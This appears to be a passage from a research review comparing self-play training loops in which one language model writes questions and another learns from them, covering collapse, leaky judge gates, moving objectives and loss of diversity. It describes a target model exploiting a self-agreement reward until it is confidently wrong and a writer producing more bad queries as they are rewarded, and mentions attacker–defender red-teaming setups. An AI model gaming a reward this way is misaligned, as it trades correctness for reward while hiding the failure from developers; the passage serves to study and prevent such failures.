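The target rewarded for agreeing with itself collapsed in both languages. If six of its 16 answers are "0" and the other ten all differ, each "0" earns 6/16 and each other answer earns 1/16. GRPO then makes "0" more likely, even if the correct answer is 4. Once all 16 answers are "0", they all earn the full reward, so every advantage is zero and training no longer corrects the model. In Python, the gap between the self-agreement reward and true accuracy reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, meaning the target almost always agreed with itself and was almost always wrong. With the gate on, the same reward did nearly as well as the truthful one, presumably because the most common answer to a well-defined program is often correct.

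Measuring the writer's success against real outputs made this collapse faster, which Pu and colleagues call the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They argue that a grounded writer concentrates on clean, well-structured programs, where the target's answers converge most easily. Since the target is rewarded for agreement, these programs speed up the convergence without making the answers more correct. The evidence for this is rather weak. Both Python runs ended near zero and differed only in speed, and in the twin task the run with the grounded writer ended higher, at 0.38 against 0.18.

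### How much can a gate let through?

A judge model will always miss some bad queries, so it matters how many a training loop can tolerate. Pu and colleagues tested this by giving each program that failed the gate a fixed probability of being admitted anyway, called the *leak rate*. They used the ungrounded writer and the self-agreeing target.

At a leak rate of 5%, the training gap between reward and true accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on held-out problems of the same kind fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Held-out accuracy was still 0.651 at a 20% leak but dropped to 0.004 at 40%. Even at 40%, a broader average over several kinds of coding problem was 0.329, slightly above its starting value. A developer who watched only a broad benchmark would notice the damage very late. Checking the reward against true answers on a sample of the training queries would give an earlier warning,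 but it requires a trusted source of answers.

The leak rate, which is the share of bad queries that pass the gate, can also understate the share of admitted queries that are bad. If half of the writer's output is bad, a 5% leak makes about 5% of the admitted queries bad. If 90% of the output is bad, the same leak makes 31% of them bad. A writer that is rewarded for bad queries will produce more of them, so a gate that seems good enough at the start may not remain so. According to work that Pu and colleagues cite, learning on a fixed set of tasks should survive any checker that does better than chance. Their gate met that standard at a 40% leak, admitting every good program and rejecting 60% of the bad ones, yet learning still failed. They attribute the discrepancy to the writer producing more bad queries as it is rewarded for them.

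Loosening the gate later in training didn't help either. A run that switched from a strict gate to a 5% leak after 150 steps had fallen to 0.420 by step 450, compared with 0.674 for a run that stayed strict. This is hard to reconcile with the run that leaked 5% from the beginning and averaged 0.668 late in training. Individual runs may vary a great deal, so I trust the exact thresholds much less than the contrast between gate and no gate.

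A strict gate prevents collapse but doesn't supply new material. In the fully grounded run, accuracy rose quickly for the first 160 steps, while the writer contributed new problems. It rose more slowly until step 440, while the target reused old problems, and then stopped rising. By the end of the strict run in the leak experiment, fewer than 1% of the writer's programs were entering the pool.

Many query games have no program to run, so a model has to act as the gate. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Evolve*, tested this with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as writer, target and judge at once. The judge rates each new question for clarity and solvability, and a question joins the pool only if it scores at least 0.7 out of 1. Without this filter, the average over 22 benchmarks fell from 59.87% to 56.15%, close to the untrained model's 55.33%. Most of the loss was on the eight benchmarks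 that least resembled the seed questions, where the average fell from 43.96% to 35.55%. (The paper prints 33.14%, which doesn't match its individual scores.)

Using separate weights for the two roles also seems to reduce labeling errors. Huang and colleagues ran R-Zero with one shared model and with two separate ones. The shared model's score peaked at 47.31% after the first round and fell to 43.89% by the fourth. Its labels were less accurate than the separate models' labels in every round, with 63.4% correct against 71.0% in the first and 32.6% against 48.8% in the third. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote.

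### An objective that moves

Even with perfect labels, the writer's reward changes whenever the target learns. Fan, Ye and Lin (2026), in *DARC*, argue that this alone makes the loop unstable, and they prove a theorem about a simple model of it. Each question has a difficulty $\tau$, and the target has an ability $\phi$. The target answers correctly with probability

$$\sigma(\phi-\tau)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\phi-\tau)}},$$

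and the writer's reward is highest when this probability is one half, as in R-Zero. Now let the target's ability rise by $\eta$. If the writer's questions cluster at a difficulty above the old ability but below the new one, any sufficiently small step that improves the writer's current objective makes its next objective worse.

For example, suppose the target's ability is 0 and the questions have difficulty 0.5, so the target solves 38% of them. That is too few, so the writer makes its questions slightly easier, at 0.4. Training then raises the target's ability to 1. It now solves 65% of the easier questions, but would have solved 62% of the original ones. The questions are now too easy, and the writer's change has left the solve rate further from one half than it would have been at the original difficulty.

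The theorem is narrower than the "structural instability" that Fan and colleagues derive from it, because it covers only a single step, and only when the difficulty lies between the target's old ability and its new one. Once the writer trains against the improved target, it will reverse direction, so a step in the wrong direction slows training but need not cause a collapse. A strictly zero-sum writer would never reverse direction in this model, because harder questions always earn more reward. It can still take a step in the wrong direction when there are several kinds of query. In the earlier game with kinds A and B, retraining the target on B changes B from the writer's best choice to its worst.

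Fan and colleagues looked for this instability by reproducing R-Zero and testing targets from different rounds on questions from different rounds, with a DeepSeek model supplying the correct answers. In a stable loop, each new set of questions should be harder for any target, and each new target should do better on any set. Neither pattern held consistently. The third writer's questions were harder than before, the fourth writer's were easier for every target, and the fifth writer's were harder again. On questions from their own round, the targets averaged about 44%, with no trend towards the intended 50%.

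Such swings could come from a writer that keeps adapting to a changing target or from one that returns to old kinds of question. The swings also came late. In Huang and colleagues' own test of the first three rounds, the first-round target scored 59%, 53% and 47% on successive sets, the orderly pattern that Fan and colleagues expected.

*R-Diverse* is the strongest evidence against their diagnosis, because it shows that a moving objective doesn't have to produce an erratic curriculum. It keeps R-Zero's moving objective but penalises repetition more heavily. Its first-round target scored 55.0%, 50.5%, 47.5%, 43.5% and 41.0% on the questions from five successive rounds. The target each writer trained against passed between 47% and 50.5% of that writer's questions.

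### Separating the two stages

DARC removes the moving objective by training the writer and the target in separate stages. The writer receives a document and a requested pass rate of 80%, 50% or 20%, and writes a question to match. A fixed model attempts each question, and the writer's reward is higher the closer the actual pass rate is to the requested one. A question that isn't grounded in the document gets a reward of −1. The frozen writer then produces up to 60,000 questions, and the target trains on them from easy to hard.

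The labels still come from a majority vote, but the voters are copies of the current target that can read the document. The target has to answer the same question without the document. The table gives average accuracy over nine benchmarks, in percent. SPICE is the earlier system whose writer also works from documents but keeps adapting to the target.

| Model | Before training | R-Zero | SPICE | DARC |
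|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 41.9 | 48.2 | 50.2 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.9 | 53.7 | 53.9 | 56.3 |
| OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base | 24.6 | 35.2 | 38.4 | 40.6 |

DARC beats R-Zero by 2.6 to 5.4 points, but R-Zero works without documents, and its scores come from another paper. DARC's lead of 2.0 to 2.4 points over SPICE is a fairer comparison, because Fan and colleagues ran SPICE themselves with the same prompts and documents. This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of separating the stages, since DARC also labels its questions differently and orders them by difficulty. Replacing its labels with a majority vote lowered the 4B model's scores by 1.7 points in mathematics and 0.5 in general reasoning. None of the ablations puts the writer back in a loop with the learning target while keeping everything else the same.

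Separation also loses much of the purpose of a query writer. Like static data, DARC's questions don't adapt to what the target currently gets wrong. An 8B model trained on questions written for the 4B model did almost as well in mathematics as it did with its own questions (70.9% against 71.1%). That is convenient, but it suggests that the questions aren't aimed at any particular model's weaknesses. Replacing the trained writer with a generic model lowered scores by only 1.2 points in mathematics and 1.4 in general reasoning. For a developer who wants to find and repair specific failures, DARC replaces the training loop more than it steadies it.

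### Many questions, one skill

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and traces several failures of self-training, including the loss of diversity, to weak checking of the results. Better checks alone can't prevent that loss, though, because a query writer can repeat itself even when all its questions are valid.

Suppose one question describes a farm with chickens and rabbits that have 10 heads and 28 legs between them, and asks for the number of rabbits. Another describes a car park with 10 motorcycles and cars that have 28 wheels, and asks for the number of cars. The wording differs, but both questions come down to

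$$x+y=10,\qquad 2x+4y=28.$$

R-Zero's penalty for repetition compares the wording of questions within one batch. Removing it lowered the first-round mathematics average from 48.06% to 45.76% in Huang and colleagues' ablation. But the penalty can't detect that two differently worded questions exercise the same skill, or that the writer asked something similar two rounds ago. *R-Diverse* calls the result a "diversity illusion". R-Zero's repetition penalty fell while repetition across rounds rose. GPT-4o judged 71% of new questions equivalent to an earlier one at first, and 84% later.

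To compare skills instead of wording, *R-Diverse* has a coding model translate each question into a short Python solution with neutral variable names, and then computes an embedding $e$ of that program. The farm and the car park should produce nearly the same program. A memory bank $M$ keeps the embeddings of all suitable questions from earlier rounds, and the writer pays a penalty for coming too close to them:

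$$P=\tfrac12\Big[\max_{m\in M}\cos(e,m)-0.5\Big]_+ +\tfrac12\Big[\operatorname*{mean}_{m\in M}\cos(e,m)-0.25\Big]_+ ,$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The maximum catches near-copies of a single old question. The mean catches questions that copy nothing in particular but stay in well-explored territory. If the closest old question has a similarity of 0.9 and the average is 0.35, the penalty is 0.25. The highest possible reward for difficulty is 0.5, so repetition can cost the writer half of it. In Guo and colleagues' system, by contrast, the diversity term is too small to outweigh a reliable trick.

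With this penalty, Qwen3-4B-Base improved in all five rounds and reached 52.59%, while R-Zero fell back to 42.9%. The 8B model reached 56.46%, while R-Zero peaked at 54.69% and was at 53.1% after its fifth round. Removing the memory penalty lowered the 4B model's final score to 49.62%, and going back to comparing wording lowered it to 50.50%. If these ablations also ran for five rounds, either half of the method alone prevents most of the collapse. The method still produces repetition, as GPT-4o judged 53% of its later questions equivalent to earlier ones.

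This is fairly good evidence that repetition helped cause R-Zero's collapse, because *R-Diverse* keeps the same models, basic loop and majority-vote labels. More varied questions may also have kept those labels more accurate, so the effects of repetition and inaccurate labels are hard to separate completely. The method needs questions that a program can solve, so it suits mathematics and perhaps tool calls, but not requests for advice.

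Variety on the writer's side creates a new problem for the target, which may forget old skills as the questions change. *DACE* (2026), a safety system built on MAGIC's attacker–defender game, measures forgetting as

$$F(t_0,t)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in H_{t_0}}\big[\mathrm{ASR}_t(x)-\mathrm{ASR}_{t_0}(x)\big],$$

where $H_{t_0}$ is the set of attacks known at time $t_0$ and ASR is the attack success rate. In the game with two kinds of query, a target that moves from A to B goes from failing 10% of A queries to failing 50%, so $F$ is 40 points. *DACE* keeps a pool of old attacks and mixes them into the target's training. *R-Diverse* does much the same, drawing 30% of the target's training questions from earlier rounds, and its final score was 1.41 points lower without them.

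### Taking turns or training together

Researchers disagree about whether the two models should learn in turns or at the same time. Guo and colleagues, who alternate, write that simultaneous training "lacks stability and controllability". Paulus and colleagues, who train both models together in AdvGame, refer to "potential instabilities inherent in alternating optimization". Neither paper supports its claim with an experiment that changes only the schedule. Guo and colleagues list GPO among the systems that train simultaneously, although GPO trains its models in turns. Paulus and colleagues cite a textbook on numerical optimisation for their claim.

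Research on robotics and control is just as divided. *UACER* (2025) attributes instability to alternation when an agent trains against an adversary. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, takes the opposite view, but it helps explain the disagreement by treating simultaneous training as alternation with very short turns, perhaps one update each. Short turns make better use of the data, but each model then faces a constantly changing opponent, while long turns let it adapt to a fixed one. The survey also warns that training can become highly unstable under any schedule if the adversary changes too fast.

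The theory of simple games doesn't fully support either side. Taking turns stops the outward spiral in the game $f(x,y)=xy$, but two models that take long turns can swap specialities forever. DARC's theorem doesn't settle the matter either, because the range of difficulties in which the writer's step backfires is only as wide as the target's improvement, so small, frequent updates narrow it.

Alternating and simultaneous updates have also each worked in some runs and failed in others. R-Zero alternates and collapsed, while *R-Diverse* also alternates and kept improving. Pu and colleagues update both roles together, and whether their Python runs collapsed depended on the gate. OpenAI trained GPT-Red and its many defenders simultaneously, with no sign of simple cycling. Early runs with a single defender had often narrowed, so the number of opponents probably mattered more there than the schedule.

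*Multi-Agent Evolve* also updates all its roles together, and Chen and colleagues report that it kept improving for more than 250 steps. They contrast this with R-Zero's three rounds, which amount to 45 steps for the target and 15 for the writer at the same batch size. R-Zero did decline in the next round, so *Multi-Agent Evolve* may really keep improving for longer, but we can't tell why from this comparison because the two methods differ in several other ways. *Multi-Agent Evolve* starts from a different model that already follows instructions, begins with 16 or 967 example questions depending on the version, scores answers with a judge instead of a majority vote, and filters its questions for quality. Chen and colleagues did not run R-Zero under these conditions.

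The ablations suggest that the run's stability doesn't depend on the interaction between learning opponents. Switching off training for the writer, the target or the judge lowered the final average by two to three points but didn't destabilise the run. Even with no training in the target's role, the model averaged 57.79%, about 2.5 points higher than at the start, presumably because all three roles share the same weights.

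The learning algorithm may also affect stability. Paulus and colleagues trained both models simultaneously in every version, and found that the GRPO version was erratic while those trained on pairwise preferences were stable. *Learning to Attack and Defend* notes that earlier work on training attackers and defenders together succeeded with PPO and direct preference optimisation but reported that GRPO was unstable. It then introduces a GRPO method that trains the two in turns. GRPO can't be the only cause of instability, because *R-Diverse* and Pu and colleagues' gated runs also use it. But a developer who switched from simultaneous GRPO to alternating PPO and saw an improvement wouldn't know which change had helped.

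The controlled comparisons test choices other than turn length: the gate in *Survive or Collapse*, the memory penalty in *R-Diverse*, shared or separate weights in R-Zero, and the off-policy samples in AdvGame. Until someone varies turn length alone, the best argument for alternation is the "controllability" that Guo and colleagues mention. A developer who trains in turns can inspect the queries and correct their labels before the target learns from them, whereas simultaneous training relies entirely on the automatic gate.

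The table rates the evidence for each remedy by whether an experiment changed only that remedy and by how large the effect was. All of these results except GPT-Red's come from models with at most 8 billion parameters.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Run each program and admit only those with a stable output | Bad queries | Strong in Python: Pu and colleagues got 0.67–0.71 with the gate and under 0.01 without, but with one model |
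| Let a judge filter questions by quality | Bad queries | Moderate: removing the filter cost 3.7 points in *Multi-Agent Evolve* |
| Use separate weights for writer and target | Bad labels | Moderate: Huang and colleagues saw three rounds of improvement instead of one |
| Train the writer first, against a fixed model | Moving objective | Weak: Fan and colleagues changed the labels and the order of questions too, and the writer no longer adapts |
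| Sample from averaged weights | Moving objective, by smoothing sudden changes | Moderate: a large effect in Paulus and colleagues' ablation, in safety training only |
| Penalise similarity to past questions, comparing skills | Loss of variety | Fairly strong: five rounds of improvement and separate ablations in *R-Diverse*, in mathematics only |
| Penalise similar wording within a batch | Loss of variety | Moderate for one round; repetition across rounds still rises |
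| Mix old queries into the target's training | Forgetting | Moderate: worth 1.4 points in *R-Diverse* |
| Train against several different targets | Loss of variety | Suggestive: OpenAI's early runs with one target often narrowed |
| Add a small embedding term and stop early | Loss of variety | Untested: Guo and colleagues report no run without them |
| Choose between alternating and simultaneous training | Moving objective | Unknown: no comparison changes only the schedule |
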